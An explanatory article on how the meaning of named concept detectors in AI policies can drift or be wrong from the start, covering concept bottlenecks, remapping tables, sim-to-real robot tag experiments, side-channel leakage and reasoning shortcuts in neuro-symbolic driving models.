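# When an AI policy's human-readable concepts change meaning after training, and how to detect it

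## What does it mean for a policy's concept to change its meaning?

In machine learning, a policy maps observations to actions. A game agent's policy turns the board position into a move, a robot's turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's turns the text so far into the next word. Most policies today are neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for an action directly from the numbers inside one. Researchers therefore tie parts of the network to concepts with ordinary names, such as "pedestrian", "in range" or "factual".

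A concept detector is the learned function behind such a name. It takes an input, or the network's internal activity, and returns a value for the concept. Developers train it on annotations, in which a person or a simulator has recorded whether the concept is present, and check it on further data of the same kind. The name then stays fixed, but the detector's referent, meaning the things in the world that set it off, may change. The surroundings or the network can change, and people can change their minds about what the word should cover. An operator who sees "no pedestrian" on a display may then believe something false, and a car that acts on the same value may keep driving.

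### Detectors inside the policy and beside it

Some detectors are a stage of the policy itself. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part computes the output using only those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such networks to grade knee X-rays for arthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to sort bird photographs into 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck networks did about as well as ordinary ones on the X-rays, but the best of them misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

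Training usually pushes down two measures of error at once:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures errors in the final output, the concept loss measures disagreement with the annotations, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the annotations stop affecting training, which then produces an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, only the annotations shape the detectors. At values in between, the task shapes them too, and Koh and colleagues note that this lets the network refine its own version of the concepts to improve its predictions. They chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) questions whether this joint objective serves the aims of a bottleneck. Developers can also train the two parts separately, fitting the second part to the true annotations.

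The same loss works for policies that learn by trial and error from rewards. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) adds λ times a concept loss to the loss of any reward-based learning algorithm. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained teams of robots to play tag this way in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their concepts include whether an opponent is within tagging range, which opponent to pursue, and which strategy the other team is following. Because the action depends on these values, a person can overwrite one and see how the behaviour changes. Researchers call this an intervention.

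Another kind of detector is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains on the internal activity of an existing network. The network never receives the probe's output, so overwriting that output has no effect on behaviour. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their ordinary networks for comparison. On the bird dataset, the probes got 9.3% of attributes wrong, while the bottleneck networks got between 3.1% and 3.4% wrong. Errors by a detector in a bottleneck can cause bad actions, whereas errors by a probe mislead whoever relies on it to monitor the policy.

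### A table that measures meaning

We need a measurable definition of a concept's meaning before we can say that it changed. The concept remapping provides one. It is the table of probabilities P(ĉ | g), which shows how often the detector returns the value ĉ when the concept's true value is g. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of the detector's outputs over all inputs whose true value is g.

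Suppose a "pedestrian" detector fires 95% of the time when a pedestrian is present and 2% of the time when none is.

| True state | Detector reports "pedestrian" | Detector reports "no pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 95% | 5% |
| No pedestrian | 2% | 98% |

If the detector were perfect, the table would have 100% on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the identity mapping, in which each concept's name matches what it detects. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for any other mapping that still produces the correct final answer on every training example.

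The table gives the probability that the detector fires when a pedestrian is present and when one is absent. An operator needs the probability that a pedestrian is present when the detector fires, which also depends on how common pedestrians are. If pedestrians are present in 10% of moments, the detector fires in 9.5% + 1.8% = 11.3% of all moments, and about 84% of those firings are correct. On a road where pedestrians are present in 1% of moments, the detector fires in 2.9% of moments, and only about 32% of those firings are correct. The table is the same for both roads, so a change in the firing rate or in the share of correct firings does not prove that the detector's meaning has changed.

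Each row of the table is also an average over very different scenes. For example, cyclists might appear in 1% of the pedestrian-free moments, with the detector firing on 90% of those and 1.1% of the rest, which gives the 2% in the table. If the car moves to a city where cyclists appear in 20% of pedestrian-free moments, the false alarm rate rises to about 19%, even though the detector treats every image the same way as before.

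When a policy has more than one concept, a separate table for each can hide the source of errors. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving network whose "red light" detector fires on both red lights and pedestrians. A table for "red light" alone would show false alarms but not what caused them. They therefore define the remapping over combinations of concepts, so that "pedestrian, no red light" has its own row. Two yes-or-no concepts give a four-by-four table, but ten give a 1,024-by-1,024 table, which is too large to fill in from real data.

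### Five routes to a different table

The table depends on three things: the detector function, the mix of inputs under each true value, and the rule that assigns the true values. A change in any of them can change the table, and in practice this happens in five ways.

The thing a concept refers to may start to look or move differently. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night. The images still show people, but the contrast and brightness have changed. A blurred camera or unexpectedly heavy fog can have the same effect. The upper row changes most, and the 95% might fall to 60%.

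Two features that occurred together in training may later occur separately. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images stood on a marked crossing, a detector that responds to the painted stripes would score very well. It would later miss a person who steps out between parked cars and report a pedestrian at an empty crossing, raising both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this. Koh and colleagues caution that a validation set may have the same skew as the training data, in which case a detector that has learned the wrong cue still shows high concept accuracy.

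The detector may fire on something absent from its training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) describes a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. For the pedestrian detector, the unfamiliar object might be a delivery robot or a life-size cardboard figure. Its developers had no reason to collect such images, so the original table contains no information about them. The resulting errors appear in the lower row.

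People may revise the definition. Suppose a regulator decides that someone riding an electric scooter on the pavement counts as a pedestrian. The images and the network's weights stay the same, but some inputs that counted as "no pedestrian" now count as "pedestrian". If scooter riders make up a tenth of the new pedestrian inputs and the detector fires on 30% of them, the detection rate drops from 95% to 88.5% on the day the rule takes effect.

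Finally, the network under the detector may change. Marconato and colleagues consider a driving network with a faulty "red light" concept that is trained further on a new task involving stop signs. Because red lights and stop signs both require the car to stop, the network may come to treat them as one concept. A probe's weights can also stay the same while the activity it reads takes a different form, either because developers have retrained the model or because earlier text in a language model's context has put it in a different internal state.

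### When the detector is right and the policy uses it differently

In a sixth case, the detector is correct, but the policy does not use its output the way people assume. This looks similar from the outside but does not change the table.

One cause is extra information in the concept's slot. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training requires each slot to contain enough information to predict its concept, but allows it to contain more. In the worst case, a slot could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss. A slot usually holds a continuous number rather than a yes or no, so 0.91 and 0.99 may both count as "pedestrian" while the difference between them tracks whether the road is wet. The policy can learn to brake based on that difference, even though a table built from the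 yes-or-no readings would show no errors.

This leakage also makes interventions less precise. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the usual way to overwrite a yes-or-no concept is to set its slot to the 5th or 95th percentile of its normal values, which also changes whatever else the slot encodes. To fix this, they add a third term to the loss that penalises anything in the slot that the true concept value does not predict. A cruder fix is to round each value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the policy.

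A policy may also be able to bypass its concepts. The "hard" version of Zabounidis and colleagues' tag-playing robots chose every action from the concepts alone. The "soft" version also had a residual, a channel for information the concepts left out, which training was meant to keep uncorrelated with the concepts. The researchers expect a policy to rely less on its concepts as the residual grows, but they left a full test of this to later work.

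Experimenters can measure how much a policy depends on its concepts. *Prism* (2026) does this for a game-playing policy that assigns each state to a concept and acts on the assignment. In one experiment, replacing the concept in each of 500 states with five alternatives changed the chosen action in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. A second experiment suppressed one concept at a time in games of Go against the program GnuGo, by playing a random legal move whenever that concept was active. Suppressing one concept, active in 15.4% of states, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Suppressing any of three others lowered it by 7 to 9 percentage points, and suppressing any of the remaining 60 lowered it by less than 5. The difference may partly reflect how often each concept comes up, since suppressing a rarely active concept triggers few random moves. Even so, someone who monitored those 60 concepts with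 perfect detectors would learn little about what wins the games.

The remapping table cannot reveal any of this, but an intervention often can. The distinction also matters for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal, because that can happen even when every detector works correctly.

### How this relates to distribution shift

Statisticians and engineers already have terms for changes between training and use. Here, x is the input and y is the answer the system should give.

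In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. The move from day to night is the standard example. A picture of a person at night is still a picture of a person, but such pictures were rare in training.

Label shift means that the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes while the appearance of each kind of case, P(x | y), stays the same. A street outside a school has far more pedestrians at three in the afternoon than at ten in the morning, but the pedestrians look much the same. As with the two roads above, this changes the firing rate and how reliable a firing is, but not the remapping table.

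Concept shift means that P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, built small game worlds where this happens. In one, only a yellow key opens the door at first, and later only a blue key does. In another, lava ends the game at first but later becomes safe to walk on. Nothing on the screen shows the change, so the agent has to discover it by trying. A "lava" detector would be as accurate after the change as before. Only the best action has changed, so a policy that still avoids lava misses the shortcut.

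Concept shift is also called "concept drift", a term that can confuse readers who come from statistics. In that phrase, "concept" means the relation between inputs and answers, not a named detector inside a policy. If y is the true presence of a pedestrian, only one of the five routes, a revised definition, changes P(y | x). Night driving, a broken correlation and an unfamiliar object all change P(x). Retraining the network changes neither, because it alters the model, not the data. A monitor that perfectly detects concept drift in the statistical sense could therefore miss four of the five routes.

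The boundaries are not always clear in the literature either. Tamang and colleagues classify the fox as concept shift, because a classifier limited to "dog" and "cat" has no correct answer for it. But for a single detector that answers "dog" or "not dog", the correct answer for a fox was always "not dog". Only the inputs have changed, since they now include foxes, and the formulas define that as covariate shift.

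### Did the meaning change, or was it never what people thought?

Two descriptions of the detector in the city full of cyclists fit every measurement. One is that "pedestrian" used to mean pedestrian and now means "pedestrian or cyclist". The other is that it always meant "pedestrian or cyclist", but the first city had too few cyclists for anyone to notice.

Philosophers of mind have argued over the same ambiguity since the 1980s. Causal theories of mental content hold, roughly, that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that a fox in poor light can cause the same thought. We would like to call that a mistake, but if a thought's causes determine its meaning, it seems just as reasonable to conclude that the thought means "dog or fox" and was correct. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known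 form in 1984, and it is called the disjunction problem after the "or".

Several proposed solutions have close counterparts in engineering. One counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, much as a developer might certify a detector for daylight. Fodor objected that the thought might then mean "dog in good light", and that nothing explains why it would still mean "dog" after dark. Another solution appeals to function. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both air pressure and temperature, but it counts as a thermometer because its function is to measure temperature.

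A third solution is that a response means whatever the teacher trained the learner to respond to during the learning period, and later responses to anything else are errors. The objection to this is especially strong for machine learning. If the learner had met a fox the day before training ended, the fox would have set off the same response. So the learner had acquired "dog or fox" by then, unless we add that the teacher meant "dog". For a philosopher who wants to explain how meaning arises in the first place, appealing to the teacher's intentions is circular.

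Fodor's answer was that foxes cause the thought of a dog only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs could still cause it. This works less well for things that look alike to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart, so neither could stop causing the thought unless the other did too. A detector that finds pedestrians and cyclists by the same upright human outline would have the same problem.

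A related puzzle is whether a concept refers to an object in the world or to the pattern that object produces in the input. "Pedestrian" could mean a person, or it could mean a person-shaped pattern of pixels, which an advertisement on the side of a bus also produces. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, consider theories that try to determine what a concept means from causal probabilities alone, and they call solving both puzzles at once "the hard problem". A remapping table also consists of probabilities, and it has the same problem because someone has to decide what g is before filling in the table.

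Engineers, though, are free to make that decision. The philosophers' concern about the teacher does not apply to them, because people agree on what a concept name means, just as they agree that "%" means percent. Here, a concept means what its annotators intended, and the remapping table measures any departure from that meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) similarly holds that, strictly speaking, only the true distribution of concepts has the correct semantics, but that in practice a detector qualifies if its predictions are indistinguishable from that distribution's.

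If a detector fires on cyclists in a new city, developers can show the same images to a copy saved on the day of release. If the copy also fires, the detector responded to cyclists from the start and the new city only exposed that response. This will be the usual finding when appearances change, correlations break or unfamiliar objects arrive, because the detector function stays the same. When developers retrain the network, the old and new copies can respond differently to the same image, which means the detector itself has changed. When a regulator redefines the word, what people intend by it changes. "The concept changed its meaning" is loose shorthand for all of these, but they need different repairs. Unfamiliar inputs call for more varied training data, retraining calls for a fresh check of the detector after each update, and a new definition calls for new annotations.

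Under this convention, a table describes a particular population of inputs, so "95% and 2%" is incomplete without the streets and months it covers. Showing a change also requires two tables, one from the time of release and one from later, both scored by the same definition. This is because a single bad table shows only that the name and referent disagree now.

Annotations are evidence of what people intended, and sometimes poor evidence. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels in their bird data noisy and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wings". A detector that correctly reported pale wings on a pale crow would be counted as wrong against these labels.

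## What happens to the concepts when a robot policy leaves the simulator?

Zabounidis and colleagues trained tag-playing policies in a simulator, then ran them on real robots without further training. They recorded the win rate and each concept's error in both settings. They also overwrote the concepts with their true values during play, which helped them locate the fault inside the policy.

### The game and its five concepts

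Two teams of equal size, attackers and defenders, play against each other. A robot can tag an opponent that is close enough and in front of it, which removes that opponent from the game. The attackers win if any of them reaches the goal. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or keep them from the goal until time runs out. Only the defenders learn. The attackers follow scripts that send them up the left side, send them up the right side, or make them act at random, each with equal probability.

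A defender's policy receives the positions, velocities, headings and tagged status of all the robots. From these, its detectors compute up to five concepts:

- Range: whether a given opponent is within 0.8 map units and no more than 36 degrees off the robot's heading.
- Strategy: whether the attackers are following the left, right or random script.
- Target: which opponent to pursue. This starts as the nearest attacker and changes only after a defender tags it, so that a robot midway between two attackers does not keep switching.
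- Orientation: the relative angle to each opponent.
- Position: the relative distance to each opponent.

With two robots on each side, the hard policy encodes all five concepts in 13 numbers and chooses its actions from those alone. The soft policy has only Range, Strategy and Target, plus a residual, which is a side channel of 23 unnamed numbers. A baseline policy has no concepts.

After 10 million time steps of simulated training, the researchers moved the policies to four Khepera IV robots, small wheeled laboratory machines, on a play area six feet square. A motion capture system tracked the robots and converted their positions and headings into the simulator's format, so the policies did not have to interpret camera images. The robots differed from the simulation mainly in their speeds, accelerations and responses to commands. Tagged robots also briefly got in the way because they had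 to drive off the field, whereas simulated ones had vanished.

### What the move did to the detectors

| Hard policy, two against two | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 83% | 25% |
| Range, share wrong | 4% | 4% |
| Strategy, share wrong | 7% | 53% |
| Target, share wrong | 20% | 92% |
| Orientation, mean squared error (angles in radians) | 0.10 | 3.48 |
| Position, mean squared error (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.81 |

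The typical Orientation error, taken as the square root of the mean squared error, grew from about 18 degrees to about 107 degrees on the real robots. A detector that guessed angles at random would have a mean squared error of π²/3 (about 3.29), or a typical error of about 104 degrees, if errors are measured the shorter way around the circle. The "Orientation" concept was therefore no better than a random guess on the real robots.

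Target's 92% error was worse than chance, which would be 50% with two opponents to choose from. The detector nearly always picked the wrong opponent, so the concept's meaning had almost reversed. The soft policy's Target detector improved, with its error falling from 24% in simulation to 13% on the real robots. Both detectors had the same name, training task and change of environment, so knowing how the environment changed would not have been enough to predict which one would fail.

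The steady 4% error for Range doesn't show that the detector works, because if an opponent is in range only 4% of the time, a detector that never fires also has a 4% error. Even a detector that is rarely wrong doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that whenever detectors are imperfect, some placement of their errors makes the policy confuse the situations whose consequences differ most. For a tag player, those might be the few moments when an attacker comes within reach.

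The real-world figures come from 20 episodes, compared with 100 in simulation. Zabounidis and colleagues give the Strategy error a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is what about 1,100 independent readings would produce. But the attackers kept the same strategy throughout each episode, so there were only 20 strategies to recognise, and the true uncertainty is probably much larger.

The baseline won 35% of its real games, more than the hard policy, after winning only 19% in simulation. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging, whatever the opponents did. A policy that ignores its opponents loses little when their movements change. But the baseline won only seven games to the hard policy's five. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in about 73% of such comparisons. The evidence supports concluding that the hard policy lost its large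 advantage, but not that the baseline was better.

### Locating the fault by intervention

The researchers then had an algorithm check the concepts at every time step and replace any wrong value with the true one. The hard policy's win rate on the real robots rose from 25% to 95% (5 wins to 19). In simulation, where the detectors were already mostly right, the same correction raised it only from 83% to 84%.

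The hard policy's action rule receives only the current concept values, because the layers that carry memory from one moment to the next all belong to the detectors. Overwriting those values therefore bypasses the detectors and leaves the action rule unchanged. If the action rule had been unsuited to the real robots, perhaps because it relied on turning faster than they could, the policy would have kept losing even with perfect concept values. It won almost every game, so the fault was in the detectors.

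The corrected policy did better on the real robots than in simulation, but Zabounidis and colleagues suspect this is because the real attackers moved and turned more slowly. If so, the easier game may have hidden some harm to the action rule.

Correcting only some of the concepts gave a less tidy picture.

| Concepts corrected in the hard policy | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
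| Range, Strategy, Target | 20% |
| Range, Target, Orientation, Position | 60% |
| Orientation, Position | 80% |
| All five | 95% |

Orientation and Position matter most. This is consistent with a separate experiment in simulation, where a hard policy trained without those two concepts won only 23% of its games.

Surprisingly, correcting Range and Target in addition to Orientation and Position lowered the win rate from 80% to 60%. Correcting Range and Target but not Strategy made the Strategy detector's errors worse. This can happen because corrections change the robots' actions, which lead to different situations and so to different inputs for the detectors. The robots also collided more when only Orientation and Position were corrected, and the collisions made opponents easier to tag.

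This difference could also be due to chance. At 20 episodes each, it is 16 wins against 12, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The jump from 20% to 80% is far too large to attribute to chance.

Whether or not the reversal is real, the effect of correcting one concept can depend on which others are still wrong, so testing concepts one at a time may give a misleading ranking. Raman and colleagues choose concepts before training by keeping those whose removal would make the policy confuse states that need different actions. When they corrected a random half of each policy's concepts in simulated tasks, policies built on concepts chosen by this method earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in a grid world with keys and doors, but only 0.5% more in a boxing game.

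### Why a side channel hides the fault

The soft policy won 51% of its games in simulation and 10% on the real robots. It lost all 20 games even with all its concepts corrected. The fall from two wins to none could easily be due to chance, but the contrast with the hard policy's 95% needs an explanation.

Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the side channel is responsible. An operator can overwrite the soft policy's concepts but not the 23 numbers in its residual, because those numbers have no names and nobody can say what their correct values would be. The residual comes from the same disturbed internal features as the faulty concepts, and the action rule keeps using it. The policy then loses even with perfect concepts, as it would if the action rule were broken.

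The tag experiment alone cannot confirm this, because the soft policy also lacked Orientation and Position. Correcting only Range, Strategy and Target did not help the hard policy either. Image classifiers provide a cleaner test, since researchers can add a side channel without changing the set of concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, corrected the concepts of classifiers given images with added noise. Once every concept was correct, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because nothing else from the image reached its second stage. Classifiers with side channels stayed less accurate on noisy images even with every concept corrected, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning. Their remedy reduces the side channel's influence when the concept detectors are uncertain, as they tend to be on unfamiliar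 images. It would give less protection against a detector that is confidently wrong.

A model can also come to rely on its side channel instead of its concepts when inputs are ordinary. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the tag study, tested bird classifiers by replacing their concept values with the true ones, replacing them with values from another image, or replacing the residual with another image's.

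| Bird classifier | No intervention | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Another image's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | n/a |
| Unrestricted side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Side channel with whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Side channel with mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

When the classifier had an unrestricted side channel, or residual, setting the concepts to their true values raised accuracy to 93%, but setting them to wrong values hardly reduced it. The classifier was mostly using the residual. An experimenter who tested only true values would have concluded that the concepts mainly determined the predictions. Whitening, which Zabounidis and colleagues also used in the soft tag policy, removes only linear correlation, and here it left much of the problem in place. Penalising mutual information, which covers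 any statistical dependence, worked better.

The size of the channel matters too. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave bird classifiers only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Correcting the concepts improved accuracy when the residual had 20 numbers but made almost no difference when it had 500, although the concept detectors were about equally good. The researchers restored the effect by adding a training penalty for wrong answers given after all the concepts were set to their true values. Their design also learns how the residual varies with the concepts, so that correcting a concept adjusts the related residual numbers. They tested this on ordinary images, so it is unclear whether the adjustment would still be right after a change like the robots' move out of the simulator.

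Removing the side channel altogether can make a policy worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when the named concepts leave out something the task needs, a model often needs some extra information to be both accurate and correctable. The simulated tag results fit the point about accuracy. With only Range, Strategy and Target as its named concepts, the policy won 23% of its games without a side channel and 51% with one, though the second figure varied widely between training runs.

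### Testing whether a concept drives the actions

Writing in true values tests the detectors, while writing in false or arbitrary values tests whether the policy uses a concept at all. Zabounidis and colleagues also ran this second test in simulation, and the responses matched the concepts' names. When they forced Range to "in range", the defenders became much more likely to tag. When they forced Strategy to "left" or "right", the defending team moved to that side. When they gave both defenders the same Target, the team won less often.

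The override and suppression experiments in *Prism*, described earlier, apply the same test to unnamed concepts. The Go-playing policy's concepts are 64 clusters of board positions, grouped by how similar their internal features are. Suppressing the cluster labelled C16 nearly halved the win rate.

The most common cluster, C47, was active in 33% of states, more than twice as often as C16, yet suppressing it reduced performance by only 9.4 percentage points. Relative to how often each was active, suppressing C16 had about 11 times the effect. Frequency therefore does not explain C16's importance, and it would have been a poor guide to which detectors to check most carefully.

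Win rates alone can also mislead. Another policy in the same study assigned every board position to a single cluster, so its "concept" carried no information about the game. It still won 98% of its games because its opponent, GnuGo, was vulnerable to constant play on the small board.

Clusters found this way have no intended meaning to depart from. C16 has no "true" value to write in, so overriding it can show that it matters but not that it is wrong. The clusters are also not very stable. Repeated runs from different random starting points produced groupings with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

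Researchers can name concepts after a policy has learned them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, named the concepts learned by a team of game agents by measuring which parts of an agent's observation each concept helped to reconstruct. In one run, "Concept 9" corresponded to a particular enemy unit. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that intervening on the internal concept "slow" in a robot model that works from images and written instructions makes the robot's arm move more slowly. Such names describe what the concepts did during the study, and like names chosen in advance, they need to be checked again when the environment changes.

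### Where the true values come from

Correcting a detector requires an independent source of true values. In the tag experiment, motion capture supplied each robot's position and heading, and an algorithm could calculate Range, Orientation and Position from those. Target followed from the nearest-opponent rule. No instrument measures a plan, so the researchers knew the true Strategy only because they had scripted the attackers. If opponents made their own plans, there might be no true value to replace the detector's output with.

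The method also needs these values at every time step, while the robots are moving. A robot that always had them could act on them directly and would not need the detectors. The test therefore suits a laboratory or a test track, where engineers can temporarily install extra instruments. Elsewhere, people can annotate recordings afterwards, at some expense. Those annotations are enough to measure the detectors' errors, but they cannot show whether the policy would have won with correct concepts, because different actions would have changed what happened next.

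## Can a concept have the wrong meaning from the start?

The tag-playing robots learned their concepts from a simulator that recorded the true value of each one, but many systems have no such records. A neuro-symbolic predictor, for example, uses a neural network to detect concepts and a fixed logical rule to turn those concepts into an answer. Because labeling concepts is expensive, developers usually train the predictor on the correct answers alone. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which a concept detector has the wrong referent on the day of release even though every answer it leads to is correct.

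### How a car learns the wrong "red light"

To illustrate the problem, Marconato and colleagues describe a car that decides from dashcam images whether to stop or go. Its rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. Each training image comes with the correct action, but nobody has recorded which images contain pedestrians.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. The correct action is to stop, and the rule produces it if either the "pedestrian" detector or the "red light" detector fires. Training penalises only wrong actions, so it does not favour either detector. The network may learn a "red light" detector that fires on both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" detector that never fires. More data of the same kind will not correct this, even if it covers every combination of pedestrians and lights, because these detectors give the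 right action on every image.

The error becomes visible when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Developers might, for example, put the existing detectors in an ambulance that follows this new rule.

| Scene | Correct action, original rule | Vehicle's action, original rule | Correct action, emergency | Vehicle's action, emergency |
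|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians, even though the images and the detectors have not changed. An emergency with a pedestrian on the road is a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended concept and its stand-in require different outputs. Comparing the detector with a copy saved on release day would not reveal the fault, because the copy has it too.

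Other shortcuts would cause different failures. If training had swapped the two names, the ambulance would still drive at a pedestrian when there was no red light, and it would wait at red lights with nobody on the road. It would stop correctly when both were present.

Formal verification may also miss a concept that was wrong from the start. Some tools try to prove statements such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian", using a trained detector to define "pedestrian". If that detector never fires, the statement counts as true of any car, even one that never stops for pedestrians.

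The same thing can happen to policies that learn from rewards. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent may collect the two items in either order, so swapping the names "pickaxe" and "gem" does not change the reward. The swap is harmless in this game, but it would matter if developers reused the detectors for a task that required only the gem.

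### Counting the wrong meanings

Let g be the true concept values in a scene, α(g) the values that the detectors report, and β the rule that turns concept values into an action. A reasoning shortcut is an α that differs from the identity but satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Here α is an all-or-nothing remapping table, meaning that every entry is 0 or 1. A network can also learn a mixture of such tables. For systems that apply their rules with probabilistic logic, every other shortcut is a mixture of all-or-nothing shortcuts, so a task without any all-or-nothing shortcuts has no shortcuts.

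The number of shortcuts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same action. Suppose the car has a third concept, "green light", and may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, of which one means go and seven mean stop. The detectors must output the one correct combination in a "go" scene, but can output any of the seven in a "stop" scene. If the training data includes all eight combinations and the network can learn any table, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 tables that never give a wrong action, and all of them except the identity are shortcuts.

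According to a theorem that Marconato and colleagues credit to Yang and colleagues, a network can have zero answer error and unlimited concept error if it is flexible enough and any answer in the data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts. Concept error here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true combination. For example, a network shown only a pedestrian could give a probability of 99.9% to "red light only" and 0.1% to the truth. It would still stop, but its concept error would be about 6.9. If it gave the truth a probability of one in a million, the error would be about 13.8, and the error would keep growing as that probability approached zero.

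The theorem shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The error is unlimited only because of the logarithm. If the error were measured as the share of scenes where the concepts are wrong, it could not exceed the share where the car has to stop, because the "go" scenes force the concepts to be correct.

Some rules do determine what their concepts mean. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "pedestrian or red light" is symmetric because swapping the two concepts leaves it unchanged.

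Suppose a detector reads two handwritten bits and a rule combines its readings. The XOR rule outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so a detector that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. If the rule adds the bits instead, the same detector makes 0 + 0 come out as 2, and training corrects the error.

| Rule | Shortcuts if the network reads both bits together | Shortcuts if it reads each bit separately |
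|---|---|---|
| XOR | 15 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 |

The sum is therefore safe only if the network processes each bit separately. A network that processes both together could output "0, 1" for "1, 0" without changing the total.

The training examples also affect whether a network can learn the wrong meanings. Suppose a network that reads each digit separately learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out, because the first fixes the meaning of 5 and the other sums then fix the remaining digits. No set of stop-or-go examples can rule out such misreadings for the driving rule.

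A second task helps only if it breaks the remaining symmetry. Exchanging 4 and 5 leaves both their sum and their product unchanged, so also training on the products of the original pairs (20 and 6) would not determine all four digits, contrary to what Marconato and colleagues suggest.

Software can check before training whether a task allows shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe one tool that does this and another that estimates how many shortcuts the task allows. Both use the rule and the concept combinations in the data, so they cannot identify which shortcut a particular network has learned.

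### When annotations solve the problem

The most direct remedy is to annotate the concepts and add a concept loss, which penalizes the model for reporting a pedestrian as a "red light" even when the action is right. According to Marconato and colleagues' summary of earlier tests, annotations prevented shortcuts in arithmetic with handwritten digits and in two sets of computer-generated shapes, but did not prevent all shortcuts in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images.

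Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured how much full annotation helps, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. With full annotation, the concepts scored 0.99 on digit addition but only 0.46 on BDD-OIA-6c, a version of the driving data with six concepts. Training on actions alone gave a concept score of 0.31 on the driving data. Both driving models chose the right action about 77% of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that one had better concepts. The low score with full annotation suggests that the concepts were hard to recognise and that ambiguity was only part of the problem, perhaps partly because the researchers trained only a small network on top of fixed image features.

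Annotations also need to cover the right combinations of concepts. Suppose the annotated images never show a pedestrian while the light is green. The detectors could be correct on every training image and still output only "green light" when someone steps in front of a car at a green light. The remapping would be the identity on every combination in the training data but wrong on the missing one. In the worst case, developers would have to annotate every combination, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations.

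If a network processes each object separately, what it learns about an object in one combination carries over to other combinations. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit to determine which digit is which. In a street image, the system would first have to find each pedestrian and traffic light, which introduces further errors.

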